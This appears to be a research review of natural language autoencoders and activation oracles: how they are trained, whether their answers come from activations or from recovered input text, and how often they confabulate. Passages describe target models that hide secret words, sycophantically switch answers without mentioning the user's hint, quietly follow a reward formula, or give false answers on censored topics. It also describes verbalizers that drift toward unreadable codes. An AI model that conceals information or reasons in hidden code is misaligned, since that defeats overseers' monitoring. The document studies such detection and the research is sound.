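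The prompt asks Claude for the four or five most important features that a language model would use to predict what comes next, so Claude's texts are not quite summaries. In one example, a passage on Korean history breaks off in the middle of a name, at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude wrote that the name of the Joseon dynasty has to be completed, that the passage is a formal historical chronicle, and that an account of a cabinet meeting should follow. Someone guessing what a model represents at that point might well list the same things.

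But they are still guesses, because Claude is given only the text and not the vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt leads Claude towards a certain kind of answer and introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly ordinary text instead of conversations, because they expected Claude to have fewer preconceptions about a model predicting web pages than about an AI assistant. They did not carefully study whether this worked.

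After the warm start, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4. The verbalizer has also learned Claude's format of short paragraphs with topic headings, and it keeps this format through the rest of training.

### Reinforcement learning beside regression

From this point on, the only feedback comes from the vectors. In each training step, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of every vector in a batch, and the program updates both models using the results.

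The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. Each description is paired with the vector it came from, so the program can calculate how to change the reconstructor's weights to bring its output closer to that vector.

This calculation doesn't work for the verbalizer, because its output is a series of words, and a word can't be changed by a tiny amount to see whether the error falls. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning instead. Suppose it writes four descriptions of the same vector, and the reconstructions have errors of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is 0.5, so training makes the description with an error of 0.4 more probable and the one with 0.6 less probable. Over many vectors, training favours the kinds of statement that reduce the reconstruction error.

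Nothing in this reward requires the descriptions to be readable. The verbalizer and reconstructor are both large language models, and they could in principle settle on a code that means nothing to a person. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs did turn into garbled text while the FVE continued to rise. Anthropic therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward:

reward − β · KL(current verbalizer ‖ verbalizer after the warm start)

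The KL divergence measures how far the current verbalizer's next-word probabilities differ from those it had after the warm start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A verbalizer trained on Claude's prose would almost never write a string of random symbols, so learning to write one often would incur a large penalty, which only a large improvement in reconstruction could outweigh. The penalty is useful only if the verbalizer's text is readable after the warm start.

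The penalty keeps the text fluent but can't make it true, and the writing still gets steadily worse during training. Part of this decline may come from using the negative logarithm of the error as the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the logarithm to handle a few abnormally long vectors in Gemma-3-27B, and it became unnecessary once they scaled all vectors to the same length. In informal tests without it, training was slower, but the writing was substantially better at the same FVE.

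Reinforcement learning raised the FVE of Anthropic's NLAs to between 0.6 and 0.8. The increase is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. Other researchers have had similar results with open models. Lek and colleagues reached about 0.75 on three of them. An independent NLA, *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, started reinforcement learning at 0.53 and levelled off at about 0.78 after 800 steps.

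### Information that earns no reward

A description can contain correct information about a vector without reducing the reconstruction error. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely vectors: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Correctly describing the vector as horizontal rules out two of them, but the remaining two average to (0, 0), the same as all four. The reconstructor must output a single vector, and with a squared error its best output depends only on the average of the vectors that fit the description. If the output must have a length of 1, the lowest possible average error is 2 with or without the description, so training doesn't reward the verbalizer for including the information that the vector is horizontal.

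Exact opposites are an extreme case, but the same thing can happen whenever a detail narrows down the possibilities without changing their average. Lek and colleagues propose a different reward, called Flow-NLA. Their reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the vector, and must estimate the noise. If the noisy copy lies about halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to identify (1, 0) as the original. The reward combines the errors at many noise levels. With almost no noise, the description adds little, and with nothing but noise, the reconstructor is again estimating an average, so most of the useful feedback comes from the levels in between.

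On the three open models, Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful for answering questions as an ordinary NLA's, and fewer of their statements were unsupported by the text.

### Changing a rhyme by editing the description

The reconstructor can also produce a vector from text that a person has written or edited. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this to check whether a description corresponds to something that affects the model's behaviour.

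Earlier research at Anthropic had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 considers possible rhymes for the end of a line before it starts writing the line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same test, a couplet that opens "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus normally continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before Opus writes the second line, a rabbit appears repeatedly in the NLA's description as the likely end of a joke or rhyme. The description also includes a quoted line about a white jacket, which isn't in the prompt.

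If the description is right about the rabbit, changing that part of the activation vector should change the rhyme. The researchers made the change in four steps:

1. They edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and left everything else as it was.
2. The reconstructor turned both the original and the edited description into vectors.
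3. They subtracted the vector for the original description from the vector for the edited one, which gave a difference vector, Δ.
4. They added Δ to Opus's residual stream at the line break, at the NLA's layer only, and let Opus finish the couplet.

The addition follows the formula

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

so if α is 0.5, the added vector is half as long as h. Using the difference has two advantages over using the edited reconstruction by itself. Any error that the reconstructor makes in both vectors cancels out in the subtraction. The model also keeps its original h, including everything the description left out.

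When α was 0.5 or more, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The researchers count the steering as successful only about half the time. Fewer than 80% of the lines ended in either word, and some were partly incoherent, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

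Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give three possible reasons for the partial result. The plan may act mainly at a different layer from the one the NLA covers, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may not have captured it well enough. A further experiment supports the first reason. They replaced h entirely with the reconstruction of the edited description, scaled to the length of h, instead of adding a difference. This did not change the result in Opus. But in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where the earlier research had located the planning, the replacement consistently produced "mouse".

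Even in the successful lines, "mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Opus had not formed a new plan for a working couplet. The added vector may just have made "mouse" more likely, whatever Opus was planning, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

The researchers addressed this in a second experiment. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Without the formula, Opus always gave an odd number. With it, Opus nearly always gave an even one and didn't mention the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's descriptions at the formula's last token to say that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded", then added the difference vector at that token. Opus gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, and it still always answered with a number.

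This is stronger evidence than the rhyme, because the edit changed what Opus did without supplying the answer. Šekrst and Geld suggest that, since the difference vector carries the content of the edit, Opus may have responded as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. On that view, the experiment shows that the state affects Opus's choice, but not that the state was a belief about rewards. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

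### What improved during training

A rising FVE means only that the reconstructions are getting better. To check whether the descriptions were also becoming more informative, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests. In each, a grader model used the description to infer something the researchers knew the activation vector should contain.

Scores on all five tests rose during training for each target model (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6). Some gains were small. On the classification test, the NLA for Opus improved only from 83% to 86%. The information needed for the remaining answers may be absent from the vector or hard to express in words, or the test may be noisy. The high starting score also suggests that the warm start had already taught the verbalizer most of what this test measures.

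The tests also show that FVE is a poor way to compare NLAs for different models. The NLA for Opus had a lower FVE than the other two throughout training but did best on four of the five tests. The three NLAs had different amounts of training, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

Lek and colleagues designed a harder test, in which knowing the topic is not enough. They paired texts that resemble each other but give different answers to a question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give opposite answers to the question of who lent the book. A judge model answers the question about one text using either that text's description or the description of its partner. The score compares the probabilities that the judge gives to the correct answer:

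separation = log [P(correct | own description) / P(correct | partner's description)]

A description that says only that somebody lent a book scores zero. Across the three open models, the separation was 0.6 to 1.1 after the warm start and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 in the first few hundred updates. So the right description at first made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the wrong one, and later about three to eleven times as probable.

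Without a description, the judge could only guess between two answers, so the typical probability of the correct one was 50%. The right description raised this to 60–67% after the warm start and to 68–82% later in training. This is a clearer improvement than Anthropic's three points on classification, and it suggests that reinforcement learning mainly adds details that distinguish one text from a similar one. The help from the right description and the harm from the wrong one both levelled off after about 200 updates, although training continued to 1,600. Unsupported statements became more common as the FVE rose.

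None of these tests shows that an NLA reveals anything that isn't already in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full text would probably do very well on all five of their tests.

### As a starting point for activation oracles

Bauer and colleagues hoped that reconstruction would be a better way to train activation oracles than predicting nearby text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already tried something similar. They took the Opus verbalizer at four points in its training and trained each version further on the LatentQA questions, so that it could give answers instead of general descriptions.

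For comparison, they used PastLens, a form of context prediction in which the model learns to reproduce the last 1 to 50 tokens before the vector. The method needs no reconstructor and no reinforcement learning. They trained PastLens models on between 16,000 and 3 million examples and then gave them the same LatentQA training.

All the oracles that started from an NLA did better than an oracle trained only on the LatentQA questions. But more reinforcement learning didn't reliably improve them, and the version from the warm start alone sometimes beat the later ones. The PastLens oracles were often about as good and took less compute to train. Their main weakness appeared in the ones trained the most, on 2 and 3 million examples. On a test about hints in the model's reasoning, these tried to reproduce the earlier text instead of answering the question.

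The comparison is rough because rewording a question could change the scores by 10% in either direction, and the LatentQA questions are a narrow set. The oracles also invented answers very confidently. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one answered that a phrase was chosen for being memorable as a brand name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that an NLA is not currently the most practical starting point for an oracle.

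One claimed advantage of NLAs over oracles is that a researcher doesn't need to know what to ask. A question can also suggest its answer. If a researcher asks an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian, it may say yes because that is a plausible reply. An NLA that mentions Russian provides better evidence, since nothing in its fixed prompt suggests the idea.

### Features and differences between models

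A verbalizer accepts any vector of the right size, even one unlike those it was trained on. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on Neuronpedia, gave a verbalizer the directions of sparse autoencoder features. For some features, it wrote passable descriptions that matched the excerpts on which the feature fires, without being given any excerpts. This would remove the need to collect examples for every unit, though Lin and Chanin call their trial very unscientific and don't know why it sometimes works.

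They also tried the reverse, using the reconstructor to turn a feature's existing label into a vector and comparing that vector with the feature's direction. The similarity was almost always very low. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the reconstructor learned to produce complete activation vectors, and a feature is only one component of each one.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used an NLA to describe differences between activation vectors. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to keep a secret word in the game Taboo. The NLA's descriptions of the difference revealed the secret word for most of the models. Further reinforcement learning on such differences improved the results, including for Taboo models not used in this training.

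### Costs

Training an NLA takes a lot of compute because two large language models have to learn together. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 graphics processors each, or 576 processor-hours, not counting the warm start. It raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Training an activation oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters, less than a third of the size, takes about 10 processor-hours.

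Using an NLA also takes far more computation than using a sparse autoencoder or a probe, which need only a few simple calculations per vector. Anthropic's verbalizers write about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full, or to describe every token while a model is in training. Researchers therefore have to choose which tokens to examine, and may miss the one that matters. Neuronpedia's public service for two open models allows 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens.

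Each NLA also covers only one layer, so examining another layer means training another NLA. However, Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an NLA still works without retraining on lightly fine-tuned versions of its target model. The reconstructions became noticeably worse only for the largest model they tested.

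## Whether the answers come from the activation or from the input text

Activation oracles and NLAs both begin as copies of the target model, so they start with everything the target learned in training. This makes their correct answers hard to interpret. Suppose the target processes the sentence "Alice is packing for her flight home". A researcher gives the last token's vector to a verbalizer and asks which country Alice comes from. The verbalizer correctly answers "France".

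The target may have retrieved "France" while processing the sentence, in which case the verbalizer could find it in the vector. But the vector may contain little more than the sentence itself. The verbalizer could then recover the name "Alice" from the vector and supply "France" from its own training. The researcher would learn only which sentence the target processed, which they already knew because they chose it. The verbalizer's answer can distinguish these cases only when the two models have learned different facts. For example, further training might teach the target, but not the verbalizer, that Alice is Peruvian. The verbalizer would then answer "Peru" if it found the target's information in the vector, but "France" if it relied on the name and its own training.

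Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information about a model privileged if one can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not by reading its text or prompting it. Text inversion, which means answering from a recovered version of the input, provides no privileged information. Context prediction gives activation oracles extensive training in recovering text.

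### A model that sees only the text

Li and colleagues first asked whether the usual tests of verbalizers could detect text inversion. They took six kinds of fact from earlier work, such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports. For example, the target processed a short text about the United States, and the verbalizer had to name the dollar. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the text and the question, but no activations.

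| Method | Average accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Average accuracy, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The trained Llama verbalizer scored higher than the text-only model on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) but lower on the countries that foods come from (0.45 against 0.58). Patchscopes received only one vector, while the trained verbalizer received one for every token. Patchscopes' scores were also unstable. Its average for Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when Li and colleagues ran the same computations one after another instead of in parallel.

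These results show that a high score on these tests is not evidence of privileged information, and the same applies to the original tests of Patchscopes on recalling facts. The results don't prove that the verbalizers didn't use the target's knowledge. All three methods used copies of the same model, so the target's knowledge and the verbalizer's would usually lead to the same answer.

### Recovering the text on purpose

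Text inversion can only explain a verbalizer's answers if the vectors contain enough of the text. To test whether they do, Li and colleagues trained models on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. Llama reconstructed new texts almost word for word from the vectors for all their tokens, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping phrases. The best score from a single vector was 13, but the reconstructions often kept the general sense. For example, the release date May 2, 2003 became September 23, 2003, and Pizza Hut Park became the Emirates Stadium.

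A second model then answered the questions from the reconstructed text alone. It averaged 0.64 with text recovered from all the vectors, the same as the trained verbalizer, and 0.31 with text recovered from one vector. Patchscopes had scored 0.38, but it inserts the vector at each of the model's 32 layers in turn, and a question counts as correct if any of the outputs contains the answer. With a single insertion, Patchscopes scored about 0.10.

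*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) turns this procedure into a standalone method. The system reconstructs a passage of up to 64 tokens from the passage's last vector, and a separate model answers questions from the reconstruction. Extra training rewards reconstructions that keep the gist, details, names and numbers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the system scored 0.61, compared with 0.48 for a LatentQA verbalizer and 0.42 for an activation oracle. The comparison somewhat favours the new system, because the model that graded the answers also supplied the training rewards.

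Zhao and colleagues asked only about the input text, so their results don't show which method is better at finding privileged information. For questions about the input text, open text inversion seems to work better than asking an oracle. Researchers can also compare its reconstruction with the original text, which helps them tell whether a wrong answer comes from the reconstruction or from the model that answered the question.

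### When the two models know different things

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues gave the target knowledge that the verbalizer lacked. They invented 72 people with six attributes each, such as a home country and a favourite sport, and trained the target on biographies and interviews about them. The target then processed the words "My name is" followed by one of the names, and the verbalizer had to state one of that person's attributes.

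The experiment had three versions. In the first, the attributes fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes, so he comes from France and likes skiing. In the third, they made up everything, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. This table shows how often each method named the right country when the target was a version of Llama.

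| Facts taught to the target | Text only | LatentQA verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the names | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first row is weak evidence of privileged information, even though the people don't exist and the LatentQA verbalizer was right twice as often as the text-only model. The names suggest the countries, and the text-only model lost points for long answers that didn't reach the country within the 20 tokens allowed. The shuffled version shows that the verbalizer relied on the names. Given activations from a target that had learned the shuffled facts, it named the country that fits the name 94% of the time and the country the target had learned 3% of the time.

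Patchscopes did better on the shuffled sports and board games, scoring 0.24 and 0.27. Most of this seems to be luck, because a text-only model given the same number of attempts scored 0.19 on both.

Li and colleagues also trained a verbalizer on made-up facts of the same kind. It averaged 0.24 across the six attributes on people only the target model had learned about, which was about the same as a probe. They then paired this verbalizer with an ordinary Llama that had learned none of the facts, and used names the verbalizer had learned. The verbalizer averaged 0.27, although the activations could not have contained the answers. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing accounts for part of both scores.

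The wording of the question can also suggest an answer. One vector came from a text about a New Zealand coin, but the question included the claim that the official currency had to be the shekel. The verbalizer answered that it was indeed the shekel.

The zeros for made-up facts are harder to interpret. The target had learned many of these facts, and it got 86% of the countries right when asked in text. But a model may recall a fact only when it is relevant to the text, and a favourite sport isn't relevant to "My name is Gravos Brixuna". If the vector doesn't contain the fact, no verbalizer can find it there. That still wouldn't justify the 94%, because a reliable verbalizer would not confidently name a country when the vector contains no information about one.

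Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with 100 invented people and open questions, using activation oracles, which have more varied training than Li and colleagues' verbalizers. Accuracy was about 5% for untrained copies of the open models and about 14% for the full oracles, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Because the names don't help in this version, oracles apparently get some privileged information from the vectors.

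The highest possible score on this test is unknown. In a related dataset, probes got only 25% right. The targets' own knowledge was also unreliable. They answered more than 80% of open questions correctly when asked in text, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, barely better than guessing.

### Oracles on safety-relevant tasks

In March 2026, another team reported that Karvonen and colleagues' published oracles for two Qwen3 models mostly did badly on safety-relevant tasks. Several of the tasks controlled for text inversion.

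One test kept the words the same and changed only what came before them. Qwen3 32B worked on problems that were either complete or lacked a necessary fact, for example a swimming pool with a known area but no length or width. The team found 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in the model's reasoning on both kinds of problem, and gave the oracle only the activations on those phrases. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same answer for both kinds of problem. Part of the reason may be that the activations contained little sign of a missing fact, since Bauer and colleagues, who adapted the task for their own set of tests, describe it as one where the target model doesn't recognise that anything is missing.

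In the test for sycophancy, the target changed its answer from A to B when the user hinted that they preferred B, and its written reasoning defended B without mentioning the hint. Given activations from the whole reply, the oracle distinguished these replies from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, in a test of only 20 prompts. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target wrote it, the oracle kept repeating "10" and "12", even when the correct answer was −8369.

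In the largest test, the team asked the oracle why the target was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of roughly 2,300 answers were correct and specific. The team then removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, which left about 5%. In a follow-up, they edited the earlier reasoning to change the reason for backtracking, but left unchanged the words whose activations the oracle received. In one case, the target was checking that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edit replaced an algebraic identity with a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer changed accordingly, but "units digit" appeared immediately before the unchanged words. Whenever the oracle's answer changed correctly in the 15 edited cases, the new answer repeated a nearby keyword like this.

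Vague answers made it harder to judge whether the oracle was drawing on the activation or the input text. A judge model classed 49% of the oracle's answers about the target's reasoning as vague or generic. Others were partly right, which can be more misleading. When the target was counting ways to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle correctly mentioned arrangements but said they were of the letters in "BANANA".

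The team had hoped to use oracles on subjects that Chinese models avoid. They had found earlier that Qwen3 32B has knowledge of topics such as the persecution of Falun Gong, but gives false answers about them or refuses to discuss them. Oracle answers that the target was withholding information about these topics were correct but uninformative, because the oracle is a trained copy of Qwen and has the same knowledge. An ordinary Qwen given only the text of the conversation did about as well, and gave more detail on some prompts.

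The team also ran the oracle on these prompts without any activations, and its answers contained censored information more often than when it was given them. Training the oracle to answer questions about hidden instructions had apparently weakened its own censorship. Without this control run, its answers would have looked like information extracted from the target model.

The oracles did better on some narrower tasks:

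- Given four possible reasons for a change of direction in the reasoning, the oracle chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a model that saw only the words in question. With 15 questions, this is a difference of about three answers.
- The oracle was much better than a text-only model at predicting the words before a given passage. This is the skill that text inversion depends on, so it isn't evidence of anything deeper.
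- The team added a direction for pirate speech to the target's activations, weakly enough that the text hardly changed. A model reading the text noticed nothing, but the oracle detected the change.

The pirate result is the most interesting of the three because the evidence was in the activations and not visibly in the text, but it comes from a single demonstration.

Bauer and colleagues attribute the poor sycophancy result largely to the oracles' tendency to answer "No". This tendency can't fully explain the result, because the 0.60 was an AUC, which a general bias toward "No" doesn't affect. An oracle's AUC was 0.83 on their own version of the task, which used different prompts, and the prompts may explain the difference.

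### A concept the oracle learns to leave out

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, from July 2026, tested whether it is better to train an oracle on the model it will be used to examine. It used versions of Qwen3-8B that keep one of five words secret, such as "leaf" or "moon". All the oracles were trained on the same questions, but with activations from different models. The table shows how often they named the secret word of models that give hints about it and whose additional training included no ordinary conversations.

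| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The oracles trained on the matching models did worst, and their failure was specific to the matching word. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, oracles trained on a "leaf" model gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and those trained on a "moon" model did the reverse.

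The oracle's own activations still contained information about the word, since a probe on a late layer could identify it well above chance, but this information didn't carry through to the output. Removing the effects of the oracle's training from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the word more than removing them from other layers did. A plausible reason is that nearly every training vector contained a trace of the secret word while the correct answers were about other things, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

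The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about the secret, and every oracle did worse on these models. The study covers one model and five words, so it is unclear how general the effect is. The results suggest using an oracle trained on the original model to study a model that has had additional training, as Karvonen and colleagues did. This may not help if the hidden trait arose before the additional training, because the original model would have it too. If the explanation above is right, an oracle trained on that model might learn to disregard the trait.

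### Results that text inversion cannot explain

The best way to answer the objection is with a test whose answer isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues' secret-word and gender tests meet this condition, because additional training puts the secret in the target model's weights and the prompt gives no clue to it. Their oracle was right 97% of the time on the gender test. Their base64 test is weaker evidence, because a verbalizer could recover the encoded instruction from the prompt and decode it.

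A secret-word test still needs a check for lucky guesses. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found "book" in 40% of an NLA's results for Qwen2.5-7B models that were hiding some other word. The check matters even more when a test allows several guesses. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a language model makes three guesses from each description.

The cleanest published control is by Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained three versions of each of four open models, one to conceal the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". All three versions processed the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and the NLA for the original model described the activations at every token. Its descriptions named the word that the version was concealing at 12% to 25% of tokens, and a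 word that another version was concealing at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was identical, the difference can only have come from the activations.

This shows that a verbalizer can convey privileged information, but a secret word is a fairly easy case. Such narrow training can leave a trace of the word even when the model is answering an unrelated question. Karvonen and colleagues tried to make their secrets less obvious by mixing in ordinary conversations, which made up 90% of the training data for the secret-word and gender models. They acknowledge that normal training changes a model in far more varied ways.

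For a model's passing thoughts about a problem, the evidence is much weaker. Bauer and colleagues' improved oracles did substantially better than the original design on their test with identical tokens from different contexts, which rules out answers based only on those tokens. But attention copies information from earlier text into later vectors, so an oracle could do well on the test by recovering some of that text.

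A stricter control gives a second model the whole context as text and trains it on the same task. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in their project, and the text-only model performed about as well as the oracle. They do not consider the result strong evidence. They say that if it held across all tasks, oracles would be no better than a text-only model for monitoring. In that case, they say, researchers could still use oracles to test whether a particular activation contains a piece of information, or to audit a model that differs from the oracle's own.

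## Whether accurate reconstruction makes the text true

An NLA's training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the descriptions are true. Many claims in the descriptions are about the input text, so researchers can check them against it. They call a claim a confabulation if the text contradicts it or doesn't support it. Most of the specific claims fail this check, though they are usually on the right subject.

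### Which claims to trust

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into separate claims and judge them. Claims about the theme of the text were right 64% of the time, claims that named a person or another entity 28%, and claims about finer details, such as quotations, 24%. Even the wrong claims were usually related to the text. For example, the NLA named a particular set of Korean royal annals when the text was about Korean historical records but didn't mention those annals.

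When the researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims about the final token were more likely to be true if they had also appeared at earlier tokens. The verbalizer describes each vector separately, so it is less likely to invent the same detail twice. But neighbouring vectors have a lot in common, so ambiguous content they share could lead to the same mistake several times in a row.

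The reconstruction error is less useful for judging whether a claim is true. The researchers deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the error increased. On average, it increased more when they deleted a true claim than a false one, and more when they deleted a false claim related to the text than an unrelated one. Both patterns were noisy in individual texts, so the reconstructor is at most a weak check on any one claim.

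These results cover only claims about the input text. Researchers can't reread the prompt to check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested. The verbalizer's claims of this kind may be correct more or less often than its claims about names and quotations.

### Starting from false descriptions

During the warm start, the verbalizer learns from Claude's guesses about what a model would represent. In July 2026, a team tested how much the final descriptions depend on these guesses. They used Anthropic's published code to train several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the guesses. With the usual guesses, the FVE reached 0.70, slightly below Anthropic's 0.75. The team attributes the difference to using a fifth as many documents.

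In one version, each of Claude's guesses included the same added sentence: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer wrote this sentence every time, but it disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into each point, for example by comparing a list to the city's "legendary merchant networks". After 200 steps, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned Carthage. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so training favoured words that helped the reconstructor. A bias in Claude's guesses will probably disappear in the same way if it has nothing to do with the activation.

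False claims that vary with the text are much harder to remove. In a third version, the team told Claude to write only false statements related to the text. Given a notice about a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The team then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the trained NLAs' claims about 1,000 new texts, calling a claim plausible if it was true of the text.

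| Claude's guesses | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As usual | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false guesses reconstructed vectors almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning made that NLA's descriptions very slightly more truthful and the normal NLA's much less truthful.

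The team suggests two explanations, which may both be right. First, a few true statements may be enough for a good reconstruction. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last token affects the reconstruction far more than the others. An NLA trained only on these last paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, false claims may also carry information. The Portuguese villages are invented, but they still point to a traditional craft, and a reconstructor could learn how Claude's inventions relate to the real texts.

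The experiment used one small, fairly old model and little training data. Even its normal NLA was much less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6, even though the Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE (0.61). This is a reason not to judge an NLA's truthfulness by its FVE.

### Does confabulation rise during training?

In September 2026, Lek and colleagues measured confabulation in the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, split each description into claims and labelled each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported by the text. It skipped predictions about later text and claims about the model's hidden computation. From the description alone, the judge also answered 12 kinds of question about the text, including its topic, sentiment and tense.

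| Target model | Claims contradicted or unsupported | Share of the description these claims take up | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |

A description can be informative even when most of its claims are wrong. One of the texts gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen NLA's description instead gives "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Two of the invented surnames sound a little like the right one. A reader would learn that the text reveals somebody's real name, but would be misled about what the name is.

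When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs for three open models, confabulation rose along with the FVE, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that it stayed roughly flat. Part of this disagreement may come from what the two groups counted as confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted false claims about the text, while Lek and colleagues also counted claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts. If training mostly adds claims of the second kind, confabulation could rise by the broader measure and stay flat by the narrower one.

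The rise in confabulation is also smaller than it first appears. Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and a confabulation index, but half of that index measures writing defects, which Anthropic also found to increase. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose by at most about 11 percentage points, from an already high level.

These differences in measurement probably don't explain everything, because the July experiment found a similar rise in implausible claims, from 79% to 92%. The choice of writer for the warm-start texts is unlikely to be the reason either, because the July experiment used Claude's guesses, as Anthropic had, whereas Lek and colleagues used texts by a Qwen model. The target models are a more likely reason, since all the evidence of a rise comes from models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Anthropic studied much more capable Claude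 models, whose verbalizers may be better at adding details without getting them wrong. Settling the question would require using the same judge on both groups of models throughout training.

In the July experiment, most of the confabulation was present before reinforcement learning began, probably because Claude has the whole passage when it writes the warm-start texts and fills them with names and quotations. The verbalizer has to produce the same kind of text from a single vector that may not contain those details, so it learns to make them up. Bauer and colleagues suspected a similar problem in the questions used to train activation oracles.

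### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues think the reward is partly to blame, because it ignores some true information. In their example of four equally likely vectors, the word "horizontal" is correct but earns nothing. More generally, if all vectors and reconstructions have length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can achieve with a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of the vectors that fit the description. Information earns a reward only if it makes this average longer. The description "right" does so, because it leaves a single vector and brings the error down to 0, but "horizontal" leaves two vectors that cancel out.

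Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the vector along with the description:

x = a·h + b·ε

Here h is the activation vector, ε is random noise, and a and b set the proportions, with a² + b² = 1. With the noisy copy, the word "horizontal" does raise the best possible reward in the four-vector example. The increase is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), as expected from information that halves the number of possibilities.

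The table compares Flow-NLA with ordinary NLAs that the same researchers trained.

| Target model | Method | Claims contradicted or unsupported | Writing defects per description | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
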